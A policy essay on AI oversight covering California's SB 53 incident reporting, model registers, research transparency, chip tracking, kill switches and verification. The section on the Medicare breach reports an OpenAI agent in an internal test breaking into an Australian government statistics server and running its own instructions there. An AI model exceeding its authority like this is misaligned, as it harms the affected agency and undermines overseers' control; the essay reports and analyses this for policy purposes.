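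The other reason is the narrow definition of an incident. A loss of control normally counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the Hugging Face attack injured nobody. In September 2026 Newsom ordered officials to work out how the definition could include such attacks (Random Lengths News, *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch*, 2026). In November the experts he appointed proposed widening incident reporting, cutting the reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, and protecting contractors and former employees who speak out (CalMatters, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*). Wiblin stresses in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that none of this is law yet. The legislature returns on 7 December.

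Anthropic and OpenAI do not seem to mind wider reporting. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ* (2026), describes the proposals that both companies sent to Newsom in October. Both want developers to report when a model gets around its restrictions or exceeds its authority. Anthropic also wants developers to publish a risk report at least twice a year, covering in-house models that are much more capable than those they sell.

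### Registration and "legibility"

SB 53 makes developers describe their precautions, but it does not create an official list of powerful models. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026), a legal scholar who sat on Newsom's panel of experts, considers this omission a mistake because courts and regulators can deal only with things they can identify. Governments learned to tax land by mapping plots and recording who owned them. Today they register companies, doctors, cars, pesticides and offers of securities, so they know whom to contact if something goes wrong.

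Frontier models largely escape the outside scrutiny that other products get. They have too many uses for the regulator of any one product to track. An engineer can buy a car and take it apart to see how it works, but outsiders, even universities, cannot repeat a frontier training run. A government that has to decide whether a danger is real must therefore rely on what developers volunteer.

In 2023 Hadfield and two colleagues proposed a national register for the most advanced models. Before offering such a model in the country, a developer would tell the government how much compute and data it used, where the data came from, how many weights the model has, what tests it ran, and what it knows about the model's abilities and risks. The developer would not have to meet any standard or run any particular test, but it could face penalties for fraud or omissions. The government would keep the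 information confidential, as it does with tax returns. The registration threshold would be set at the point where officials no longer understand the technology, which may not be the point where models become dangerous.

Hadfield takes the word "legibility" from the political scientist James Scott, who used it largely as a warning. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), Scott described how officials who simplified a society to observe it could also more easily tax people, conscript them and impose disastrous plans. A register of models is a much smaller intrusion than a register of surnames, since it would list a few companies' products and no private citizens. A greater worry is that the register would be confidential, giving officials an overview of the whole industry that voters lacked, unless another law made some of it public.

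Hadfield's plan also goes further than disclosure, because commercial buyers would have to check that a model is registered, much as employers check that a new worker may legally work in the country. The rule would also cover foreign developers, who could not sell to law-abiding firms without registering. If officials suspended a registration, every law-abiding business would have to stop using the model. That comes close to the power of a licensing authority, except that developers start with permission instead of having to earn it.

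The way buyers check a model's registration also affects their privacy. Hadfield suggests that a customer's software might verify the registration each time it calls the model. If each check went to a government server, the state could record which businesses used which model and when. If companies instead downloaded a public list once a day, they could check registration nearly as well, and officials would learn nothing about the customers.

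### The Medicare breach

An incident in Australia offers a test of these duties. On 18 June 2026, Californian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending as part of an internal test. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the incident using almost 100 pages of official emails and text messages. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then made the Medicare server carry out its instructions, read parts of internal program files, and created a small test file. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

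The breach took place on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, 54 days later, after reviewing billions of test and training runs. The company first told anyone in Australia 29 days after that, on 10 September, when it emailed an inbox where members of the public report security flaws. Staff noticed the email the following afternoon. Services Australia, the agency responsible, confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the site offline that evening. The prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute heard about it on 19 September.

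OpenAI attributed the gap between August and September to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. A legal deadline would have left less time for that investigation. The table assumes that OpenAI discovered the incident on 12 August and that each rule applied to it.

| Rule | Latest date for the report | Time saved |
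|---|---|---|
| California now: 15 days | 27 August | 14 days |
| EU code of practice, for serious cybersecurity breaches: 5 days | 17 August | 24 days |
| New York from 2027: 72 hours | 15 August | 26 days |
| Proposed Californian rule: 48 hours | 14 August | 27 days |

California's present rule almost certainly did not apply, because nobody was killed or injured and the breach of a statistics site caused far less than $1 billion in damage. New York's law had not taken effect. The European rules concern models on the European market and are unlikely to cover an internal test that affected only Australia. Even if these rules had applied, they would have required OpenAI to report to officials in California, New York or the EU, but not to the Australian agency whose server was open to attack. Singer and colleagues expect many governments to want reports when models cause serious harm within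 their borders. In a case like this, the most useful rule would require the developer to tell the victim within a few days of discovery, whether or not anyone was hurt.

SB 53 does not define "discover", as Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* warns company lawyers, so the date of discovery is open to argument. A company might claim that it had discovered nothing until it finished checking the facts, and a shorter deadline might then only lead to a longer investigation. Lawmakers could count the deadline from the first reasonable suspicion and let the company correct its report later.

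A reporting deadline would not have shortened the first 54 days, because OpenAI had not yet noticed anything to report. To shorten that period, a law would have to require developers to monitor their models during tests. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI now supports such a rule and wants SB 53 to require monitoring of models in training or evaluation for conduct that could breach another organisation's security. Developers would be monitoring their own software, and the rule needn't give the state access to anybody's conversations.

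The Australian government had its own reasons for secrecy. On 18 September a Services Australia official wrote that he would seek OpenAI's agreement to publish nothing about the breach without mutual consent. Discretion makes sense while a flaw is open, because an announcement helps criminals find it, but by then the site had been offline for three days. The message is public only because a senator asked for the documents and the government tabled them in parliament. A confidential report to a regulator would have protected the server just as well, but it would not have shown citizens how slowly the warning passed between offices.

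### Total research transparency

Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a joint American and Chinese slowdown, calls for "total research transparency". Everyone would have access to almost everything that frontier researchers can see, including their code and experimental results. Anyone could also buy computing time in the same data centres and run experiments on the latest models.

The plan separates data centres that develop models from those that only run finished ones. In the development centres, information would go into three databases:

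- A closed database would hold the weights, some of the training data and other sensitive material. No human could look at it directly.
- An internal database would hold everything else, including code, prompts and the models' written reasoning. People could read it only inside the secure site.
- A public database would record everything that enters or leaves the site, including what researchers do on the computers and what members of the public ask to see.

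Outsiders could request anything in the internal database, but only about one megabyte a second could leave the site. People would bid for this bandwidth, and everything they took out would also go into a free public copy. The limit works because code takes up much less space than model weights. A program with a million lines of 40 characters takes up 40 megabytes and would leave in 40 seconds. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up a million megabytes and would need more than eleven and a half days, even using all the bandwidth. A thief who could disguise the weights in 1 per cent of the traffic would need over three years. The limit alone would not stop a determined thief, but he would have to keep up the disguise for a long time while anyone could examine the traffic.

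The AI Futures Project compares this with two more secretive arrangements. Under "filtered transparency", American and Chinese auditors work alongside the researchers inside the secure site, and the public gets redacted reports approved by both governments. Under "algorithmic security", researchers and auditors stay on site and may not send information out. The authors guess that about 67 per cent of new algorithms would leak to hidden projects under total transparency, 47 per cent under filtered transparency and 14 per cent under algorithmic security. They call these figures very rough and say they are not security experts. If the guesses are roughly right, filtered transparency would give up most public scrutiny and still leak nearly half the new algorithms, because people remember good ideas when they leave the site.

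They prefer openness mainly because they fear bad regulation more than hidden projects. Without openness, officials deciding whether a new method is too dangerous would depend on experts from the companies they regulate. If the evidence were public, academics and competitors could point out mistakes. Companies would also have less reason to race for better algorithms if rivals could copy each one immediately.

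The authors claim that openness restrains governments too. Suppose a regulator orders a company to stop an experiment, and the company says the real motive is political. If the records are secret, a judge has to choose between two interested parties, but if they are public, independent experts can testify about whether the experiment was dangerous. Openness would also make it harder for a government to have a developer secretly train a model to favour those in power, because anyone could examine the training records. If only selected auditors could see them, auditors who shared the government's politics might let it pass.

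This is a good answer to the fear of arbitrary power, but the plan would still need a strong state. Officials from both countries would have to use monitoring devices to check that the companies' records are complete. They would also have to stop people from doing frontier research elsewhere, or the records would omit the most important work. The plan shields customers' data from researchers and the public, but the researchers would work under permanent public observation. Some might avoid asking awkward questions or trying ideas that could look foolish, which is the chilling effect that critics of surveillance worry about.

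Companies would object that Plan A destroys their trade secrets. Patent law also makes inventors publish how their inventions work, but it gives them a temporary monopoly in return, which Plan A does not. Developers could still earn money from their computing capacity, their customers and their model weights, which would stay secret, but they would have much less reason to pay for research that competitors can use the same day. Plan A treats this as partly an advantage, because it aims to slow the improvement of algorithms. Anyone who expects large benefits from faster progress will see it as a drawback. Research that could embarrass a company might decline the most, and Plan A concedes that developers may avoid looking for misbehaviour in their models if they cannot keep the results private.

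Publishing algorithms could help hidden projects, which is harder to accept on the plan's own terms. If a published algorithm cut the necessary computing to a tenth, the three-month run described earlier would take 2,100 chips and 2.3 megawatts instead of 21,000 chips and 23 megawatts, and would be far easier to hide in an ordinary commercial building. The plan's remedy is to prevent companies from developing such algorithms at all, which would bring back the research limits that raise the strongest liberal objections.

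More limited forms of openness avoid most of these drawbacks. A developer can publish test results, incidents and how much computing power it uses to automate AI research without revealing its algorithms. Such reports give little help to a hidden project, but readers have to trust the developer to report accurately.

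## Monitoring chips, data centres and cloud customers

A developer's reports of its own computing use may be inaccurate, but a government can also collect records from the companies that make and ship the chips for a large training run, and often from a company that rents them out. The government can use these records to estimate how much computing the developer uses, though it can learn little from them about what the chips compute.

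Chips are easier to track than code, which people can copy without leaving a trace. A chip can be in only one place, and an H100 costs $30,000 to $40,000, so its owner has good reason to know where it is. A few companies also dominate the industry. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of them, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips.

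Smugglers still get chips into China. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites a 2025 Financial Times investigation, which found that $1 billion of Nvidia chips had secretly reached China through South-East Asian ports over three months. Erich Grunewald, a researcher quoted in the article, says that a shell company usually imports the chips legally into a country such as Malaysia, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. Some shipments contain 10,000 chips. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that American prosecutors charged three people in March 2026 with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of chips.

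### From the factory to the customer

Suppose TSMC makes an Nvidia chip, an exporter sells it to a data-centre company in Malaysia, and that company rents it to an AI developer. The table shows what a government could learn by collecting all these firms' records.

| Step | Who holds the records | What the state could learn | What it would still not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory | Chipmaker | How many chips of each type, and who designed them | Who will use them |
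| Sale | Exporter | The buyer, its parent company, the destination and the quantity | Whether the buyer will secretly resell them |
| Data centre | Operator | How many chips it has installed and how much power they use | What the chips are computing |
| Rental | Cloud provider | Who rents the chips, who owns that customer, and for how many hours | The customer's code, data and results |
| Finished product | AI developer | Nothing, unless another law requires it | Who uses the model and what they ask |

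Some governments already collect some of this information. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes new monthly reports on certain American chips that go to American-owned companies in Malaysia and four other countries. Exporters must report the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any further users, the product, its processing power, the quantity and the date. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

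Chatbot users are customers of the AI company and do not appear in the records of the data centre that the company rents from. Officials could therefore identify everyone who rents a large cluster without learning the names of any chatbot users. Small cloud customers, such as a person who rents one server for a website, are more exposed because they rent from the cloud provider directly. The effect of a know-your-customer rule on privacy depends heavily on how large a customer must be before the rule applies.

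### The rules so far

President Biden's order of October 2023 relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial supplies. A company training a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP had to tell the government about its training plans, how it protected the weights and the results of its safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³. Anyone who acquired a cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 50,000 H100s at their eight-bit peak, had to report its location and total power. The order did not make developers wait for permission. The general reporting requirement lapsed when President Trump revoked the order.

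The Commerce Department proposed a know-your-customer rule for cloud companies in January 2024. American providers would have had to verify the identity of their foreign customers and collect details such as their physical addresses, payment sources and IP addresses. They would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help in cyberattacks. The identity checks would have applied to accounts of any size, even a foreign student renting a small server, and providers would have needed some way to tell which customers were American. Apart from any constitutional objection to collecting such records, the proposal would have been more intrusive than its aim required. The Biden administration left office without finalizing it.

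In January 2026 the Trump administration set conditions for selling some advanced chips to China. According to Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026), officials had previously refused such exports by default and would now consider them case by case. To qualify, a chip must score below 21,000 in "total processing performance" (TPP), roughly its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 16,000. The chip's memory must also transfer less than 6,500 gigabytes a second. Other conditions include a ban on military use, third-party testing and a 50 per cent cap on sales.

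Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, adds that chipmakers must identify their customers as banks do, show that those customers identify their own customers, and certify the customers' physical security. He uses these conditions to argue that the United States had quietly adopted much of what critics call dystopian in Plan A. But according to Fudan University, the policy concerns buyers in mainland China and Macau. An American company buying chips in the United States would not have noticed it, so the lack of protest is weak evidence that Americans would accept the same rules at home.

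Knowing who a customer is also doesn't settle whether to sell to it. Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. The approvals included 225,000 chips for Tencent and Alibaba, both now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. The officials knew who the buyers were when they approved these sales, so a better customer register would not have settled the decision.

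The US administration withdrew a broader draft in March 2026, before it took effect. According to Fudan University, the leaked plans would have set requirements for chip purchases worldwide based on their size. A buyer of more than 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would probably have had to disclose its business model, its tenants and even the architecture of its AI models. A buyer of more than 200,000 would have had to invest in American AI, and its government would have had to give security assurances. The investment requirement would not have helped officials learn how a foreign data centre used its chips. Saif Khan, a former Biden official, worried that the administration wanted leverage over allies more than security.

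### Renting computing power

Chinese companies could not buy the most advanced chips, but they could apparently rent them in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export-control agency, set out to stop this with a newer rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Since 19 November 2026, an exporter has needed a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance), or about 750 H100s, to a company covered by the rule. The rule covers companies based in, or with an ultimate owner in, China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

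Exporters must keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers and their owners. If the data centre won't provide enough information, the exporter must resolve the doubt before selling. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the threshold can apply across several linked sites, so a customer cannot avoid it by renting 500 chips in each of two connected buildings. The rule also applies if a data centre takes on such a customer after receiving the chips. Data centres that already served these customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The agency exempts systems that only recommend products or posts to users.

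This approach leaves small customers alone and collects the ownership information the government needs to enforce a restriction on Chinese companies. Its legal basis is less reassuring. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the agency had previously advised that export rules did not cover providing computing capacity as a service. The agency now claims that its 2023 rules already prohibited renting that capacity to Chinese companies, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Companies that relied on the earlier advice may have broken the law without knowing it. A narrow reporting duty gives little protection against arbitrary power if officials can reinterpret it retroactively.

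### Who is caught

The cost of a training run shows what kinds of customer a threshold affects. The earlier estimate of 21,000 H100s for three months assumed eight-bit arithmetic. With 16-bit arithmetic an H100 is half as fast, and at 40 per cent of its peak it performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second:

- 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds
- 2.5 × 10¹¹ ÷ 3,600 = about 69 million chip-hours
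- 69 million × $2 an hour = about $140 million

Finishing in three months would take about 32,000 chips. The rental price of $2 an hour per chip is an assumption, and prices vary with the contract and demand. Each extra dollar an hour adds $69 million to the cost. With the faster eight-bit arithmetic, the run would cost about $93 million.

The next table applies the same assumptions to other cases, including the revoked 2023 order.

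| Training run | Chip-hours | Rent at $2 an hour | Compute rule that would apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hospital's model of X-ray images, just above 10²³ FLOP | 69,000 | $140,000 | None of those discussed here |
| A laboratory's model of DNA sequences, just above 10²³ FLOP | 69,000 | $140,000 | 2023 order |
| A Chinese-owned company's run on just over 750 chips abroad for three months | 1.6 million | $3.3 million | November 2026 rule |
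| A general-purpose model just above 10²⁵ FLOP | 6.9 million | $14 million | EU AI Act |
| A general-purpose model just above 10²⁶ FLOP | 69 million | $140 million | 2023 order and California's SB 53 |

Few universities could afford a training run above the general 10²⁶ threshold, and no hobbyist would reach it by accident. But a modest research grant could pay for a $140,000 run that crosses the biological threshold. The Biden administration may have had good reason to set that threshold so low, since a model of DNA could help someone design a pathogen even if the model isn't large. However, the rule would have affected ordinary laboratories, so its supporters cannot defend it by saying that it would affect only a few giant companies.

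If the price of computing falls by 30 per cent a year, as Alexander says chip prices do, the $140 million run will cost less than $25 million in five years, and a fixed threshold will apply to many more organisations.

A customer may try to avoid a reporting threshold by dividing a run among several cloud companies. If five unconnected providers each sold 14 million chip-hours for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, each would see only a fifth of it. A regulator could catch this by having providers report at a lower level and adding up the totals for each customer and its subsidiaries. The regulator would then receive more reports about harmless work, but would still need only names, owners and chip-hours.

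### Checking where a chip is

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, deals with chips that disappear after export. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by early December congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill. The defence bill has passed every year for half a century, but neither bill had become law by 4 December.

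Under a proposed bill, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad. One draft published by the House Rules Committee allows regular audits at the buyer's site, or certificates from an American company that it still controls the chips, instead of a device in the chip. A June 2026 version (House Rules Committee, 2026) would give the department a year after enactment to impose the requirement. PolicyRisk, a website that summarises bills, says the department could also keep a record of each exported chip's current location and user, though the final text may differ.

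The electronic option works by measuring delay. Suppose a chip is meant to be in Malaysia. A trusted server in Singapore sends it a message, and the chip replies with a cryptographic signature that proves its identity. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less proves that the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a round trip there would take at least 26 milliseconds. A slow reply does not prove that the chip has been smuggled, because a congested network also causes delays.

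The electronic check is probably the least intrusive of the three options. The server receives the chip's identity and rough distance but no information about its work, while an inspector walking through a data centre may see much more. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that regular inspections give smugglers time to move the evidence, and argues that inspectors should come at random or at very short notice, as they do at nuclear sites. Surprise visits would improve enforcement, but they would also give officials more power to harass a company they dislike.

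The chip industry has given conflicting accounts of whether location checks are practical. Its trade association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could track the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). He has nothing from them in writing. Nvidia would now find it hard to argue that tracking is impossible, because on 30 November it announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track the location of processors for American government audits.

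### Kill switches

In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. Chinese officials pointed to American proposals for location tracking and to claims that Nvidia could shut chips down remotely. A few days later David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, replied in a blog post that the company's chips had no backdoors or kill switches and should never have them. He argued that hackers would look for any hidden control, and that one flaw could endanger every system that used the chips. His example was the Clipper chip, an American encryption device of the 1990s with built-in government access, in which researchers found security flaws.

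Reber's argument is strong against a device that can disable a chip. If one government holds the key, anyone who steals it can shut down hospitals and banks along with AI laboratories. The argument is much weaker against a delay-based location check, which relies on a signature that modern AI chips can already produce and gives nobody a way to disable the chips. China's complaint covers both, and from its point of view location checks are also a threat, because a rival that knows where a country keeps its chips can guess which data centres matter most and may want to attack them in a war.

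Liberals have a further reason to treat the two kinds of device differently. When officials order a company to stop a training run, they have to name the company and give a reason, and the company can ask a court to suspend the order. With a remote switch, officials can stop the run first and justify it afterwards. If the chips require a fresh digital licence every month, a delay at the agency would be enough to turn them off. Neither type of switch can detect whether the work it stops is dangerous.

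Under Plan A, the United States and China would both eventually be able to halt the chips in the data centres the plan covers. They would do this with cryptographic software, and with cruder switches until that software is ready. This makes sense if neither country trusts the other to keep an agreement, but it would give each government power over the other's economy as well as over its own companies. A plan of this kind could reduce the danger by separating the chips used for training from those that run finished models, and allowing only the training chips to be halted.

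Foreign companies have the least protection under such schemes. An American company can lobby Congress or sue if officials treat it unfairly. A Malaysian data centre has far less influence in Washington, yet it may have to hand over customer records to keep buying chips. Fudan University says the withdrawn draft could have turned foreign data centres into American "enclaves" on other countries' soil. The complaint suits Chinese interests, but in Pettit's terms it is a serious one, because these companies would be subject to a government that they did not elect and may be unable to challenge.

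### Are chips like prescription medicines?

Alexander's comparison with controlled medicines, introduced earlier, depends on distinguishing two kinds of harm from regulation. A rule can directly deprive people of something they want, and enforcing it can do indirect harm, as when a ban on cocaine leads to armed police raids and drug cartels. He thinks the direct harm from Plan A's chip rules would be a price rise of perhaps a few per cent. Chip prices for a given amount of computing are falling by 30 per cent a year, so a 3 per cent rise would set buyers back by about a month.

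He relies on the example of Xanax to address indirect harm, and adds that chip factories should be easier to regulate than drug factories because they are fewer and belong to larger companies. He guesses that Plan A would move the chip industry from about the 50th percentile of American industries to the 95th in how annoying its regulations are.

A footnote shows how uncertain that guess is. Alexander estimated that the burden would rise from the 40th to the 75th percentile. A chip expert he consulted estimated a rise from the 20th to the 95th, and the AI model Claude Fable's estimate was from the 60th to the 97th. The increases range from 35 to 75 percentile points. Nobody measured how much time or money companies would spend on compliance.

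The analogy with medicines works well for registration and inspection. Both systems put most of the paperwork on businesses that already keep careful stock records, and the state can trace large quantities without searching homes. The analogy also suggests where problems are likely. Alexander admits that doctors and patients put up with extra forms, missed prescriptions and occasional severe shortages. For some medicines, including Adderall, federal officials set yearly production quotas. Plan A's ceiling on AI development could similarly cause more frustration than its paperwork, because a company could fill in every form correctly and still not be allowed to train a better model.

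But Xanax and cocaine fall under the same federal law, the Controlled Substances Act, so a system of registers and inspections for factories can coexist with police raids on people who get the drugs elsewhere. Harsh enforcement becomes more likely when many people want a product, can hide it easily and can profit from selling it illegally. Today only large organisations can use thousands of AI chips, so most enforcement involves companies and customs officers. Smugglers already make money from chips, though, and the comparison will be less reassuring if small quantities of hardware become dangerous.

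The analogy also fails for some of Plan A's stronger measures. Officials have to keep watching a chip because it works for years and its owner can put it to a new use at any time, whereas a pill is gone once swallowed. Drug regulators have no equivalent to switching off chips across the country. After 2030, Plan A would also stop companies from training new open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Alexander calls this a real loss of freedom, but points out that nobody would search people's computers for existing models.

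He is right that requiring chip factories to register does not amount to a surveillance state. The comparison with medicine supports that conclusion, but it has almost no bearing on remote switches or limits on research, which need a separate defence.

### Counting money instead of operations

A law can also select which companies to monitor by how much they spend. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose applying frontier AI rules to large developers as organisations. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. Ball co-wrote the paper before he joined the White House science office.

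Some argue that training compute has become a poor guide to danger. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which works through a problem before answering and performs better when given more computing power to do so. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding but almost certainly used less than 10²⁶ FLOP in training. A developer can also run dozens of small models together, and a compute threshold applied to each model would not measure what they can do together.

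Even the amount of training compute is open to dispute. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether it should include the computing used to produce synthetic training data, or the work repeated after a run crashes. If a model keeps learning while customers use it, all of its computing might count as training. Companies could exploit such questions to stay just below a threshold. To catch them, regulators would have to examine training methods in detail, which would make a supposedly simple rule more intrusive.

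A spending threshold avoids many of these questions. Tax authorities and auditors already examine company accounts, and a company's budget changes less abruptly than the design of its models. A high threshold also exempts start-ups. Because the rules cover the whole organisation, they can also address dangers unrelated to any particular model, such as an employee stealing a powerful algorithm.

At present the two approaches would probably cover many of the same companies. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took 9.6 per cent of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. If a company with the same pattern spent $140 million on a final run of 10²⁶ FLOP, it would spend roughly $1.5 billion on research compute in total, well above Ball and Ramakrishnan's example threshold. At MiniMax's share of 22.6 per cent, the total would be only about $620 million. An efficient developer could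 therefore cross the compute threshold while staying below the spending threshold, unless wages and other research costs made up the difference.

A test based on research spending could miss an efficient company that may be just as dangerous as a wasteful one. A developer that copies a rival's published methods, or steals its weights, could also have a powerful model while spending comparatively little on research. A company might classify its spending as something other than AI research or divide it among subsidiaries, so the law would need to count related companies together. The sample definition is also open to dispute because it depends on whether a developer aims to produce reasoning comparable to a typical human's. Under California's revenue test, a laboratory with billions from investors but nothing yet to sell would escape the law's heavier duties.

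A developer knows its whole research budget, so a spending threshold is a sensible way to decide which developers must publish safety frameworks or report incidents. A cloud provider doesn't know that budget, but it already counts chip-hours for billing and could report its largest customers at little extra cost. For developers that own their chips, the government would need chip sales records or reports from data centres instead.

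## Verifying compliance without seeing everything

Records from chipmakers and cloud companies can show that a developer rented 30,000 chips for three months, but not whether it trained a forbidden model on them. To find out, an inspector would seem to need the developer's code, data and weights, and perhaps its customers' conversations. No company wants to give these to a regulator, especially a rival country's. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to let an inspector confirm that a developer followed a rule while learning little else about its work.

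### Structured transparency

A sniffer dog at an airport can check a suitcase for explosives without anyone reading the letters inside. Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, use the term structured transparency for arrangements that give people the information they need for an agreed purpose and keep the rest from them. They split the problem into five parts, which would look like this in an AI inspection:

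- Input privacy: the inspector can run a test on the developer's files without reading them.
- Output privacy: nobody can work back from the test result to the contents of the files.
- Input verification: the inspector can be sure that the files are the real ones.
- Output verification: both sides can be sure that the test ran correctly.
- Flow governance: neither side can change the question without the other's consent.

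Cryptography can help a lot with privacy and verification. But flow governance, which is control over who can change what information is shared, depends mostly on law and politics, because officials who are allowed to ask whether a training run exceeded a limit could later want to know what the model's users are saying.

Arms-control researchers have worked on a similar problem. A country that agrees to dismantle nuclear warheads has to prove that the objects it takes apart are real warheads, but it will not reveal their design. Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed a solution in 2014, in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*:

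1. The inspectors choose a reference warhead at random from the country's deployed missiles, which are unlikely to carry fakes.
2. The country will send neutrons through each warhead into a bank of detectors. The raw counts would reveal the design, so it secretly loads every detector beforehand with the number that a genuine warhead would leave missing. If 700 neutrons should reach a detector, the country preloads it with 300.
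3. The inspectors decide at random which bank of detectors goes behind the reference warhead and which goes behind the one they are testing.
4. If the two warheads match, every detector ends up at about 1,000, and the inspectors see a blank image.

If a country prepared one detector bank to suit a fake, there would be an even chance that the inspectors would put that bank behind the real warhead, where the image would not be blank. Physicists tested the idea in 2016 on patterns of metal cubes, but no treaty has used it. AI is harder to inspect in this way, because a training run is months of changing computation and there is no genuine run to compare it with.

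### Six layers of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of the options. The working paper draws on 18 expert interviews, considers only projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months, and assumes that the inspected country is determined to cheat. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) also sees limits to what states could verify, and expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile devices such as weapons.

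According to Baker and colleagues, inspectors must check that what a developer says about its large computing jobs is true, including the results of any safety tests. They must also check that there are no other large jobs in known or hidden data centres. The paper describes six largely independent "layers", each of which could in principle make both checks alone.

| Layer | How it works | What the inspector could learn | Main difficulty |
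|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The chip keeps signed records of what it runs | Which programs ran, and possibly much more | Neither side may trust the chip's maker; insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted intercept data passing between chips | Fingerprints of the data, or the data itself | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
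| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar devices show how hard the chips worked; separate computers repeat some of the declared work | Whether the declared work accounts for all the computing | Needs trusted computers and better methods of analysis |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations in confidence | What employees know | Depends on how many people are in on the secret, and how loyal they are |
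| Interviews | Inspectors question employees and look for inconsistencies | What employees know | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Spies, hacking and intercepted communications | Potentially anything | Hard for anyone else to check |

Programmes that rely on employees could offer some assurance with little preparation. The technical layers will probably remain evadable until researchers make substantial progress. Baker and colleagues think the speed of that progress depends on investment, pilot projects and attempts to break the systems. A government that wanted to verify an agreement next year would therefore have to rely mainly on questioning people and spying on them. Civil libertarians have a reason to support research on the technical methods even if they dislike the agreements, because those methods can be made to reveal less.

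The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) is more optimistic. It lists several things that inspectors can verify now or soon, including the amount of computing, its division between training and inference, the rough or exact location of chips, and the origin of training data. The difference is probably due to whom the inspectors are checking. A national regulator can fine a company for lying and return the next day with more questions, so it can accept weaker evidence than two rival powers would need.

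Verification methods fall far short of what an agreement between rivals would need. Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A would bring about 99 per cent of the world's AI compute under verification. Yet he reports that, by the plan's own assessment, core work on physical inspection, side-channel leaks and large-scale monitoring has not started or is behind schedule.

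### Attestation and confidential computing

With hardware attestation, a chip can prove which program it is running:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret key in the chip and publishes a matching public key.
2. When a job starts, a protected part of the chip calculates a hash of the program. A hash is a short string of digits that serves as a fingerprint. The same file always gives the same hash, and any change to the file gives a different one.
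3. The chip signs the hash with its secret key.
4. The inspector checks the signature with the public key, and compares the hash with that of a program both sides have approved.

The inspector learns that the approved program ran, but sees none of the data that passed through it. Confidential computing adds a sealed area of the chip, where even the owner of the data centre cannot read the data. Suppose a regulator has a secret set of questions about biological weapons and a developer has a secret model. They could both load their files into the sealed area, run an agreed program there and take away only the score. Some of these features are already common because companies use them to protect against hackers.

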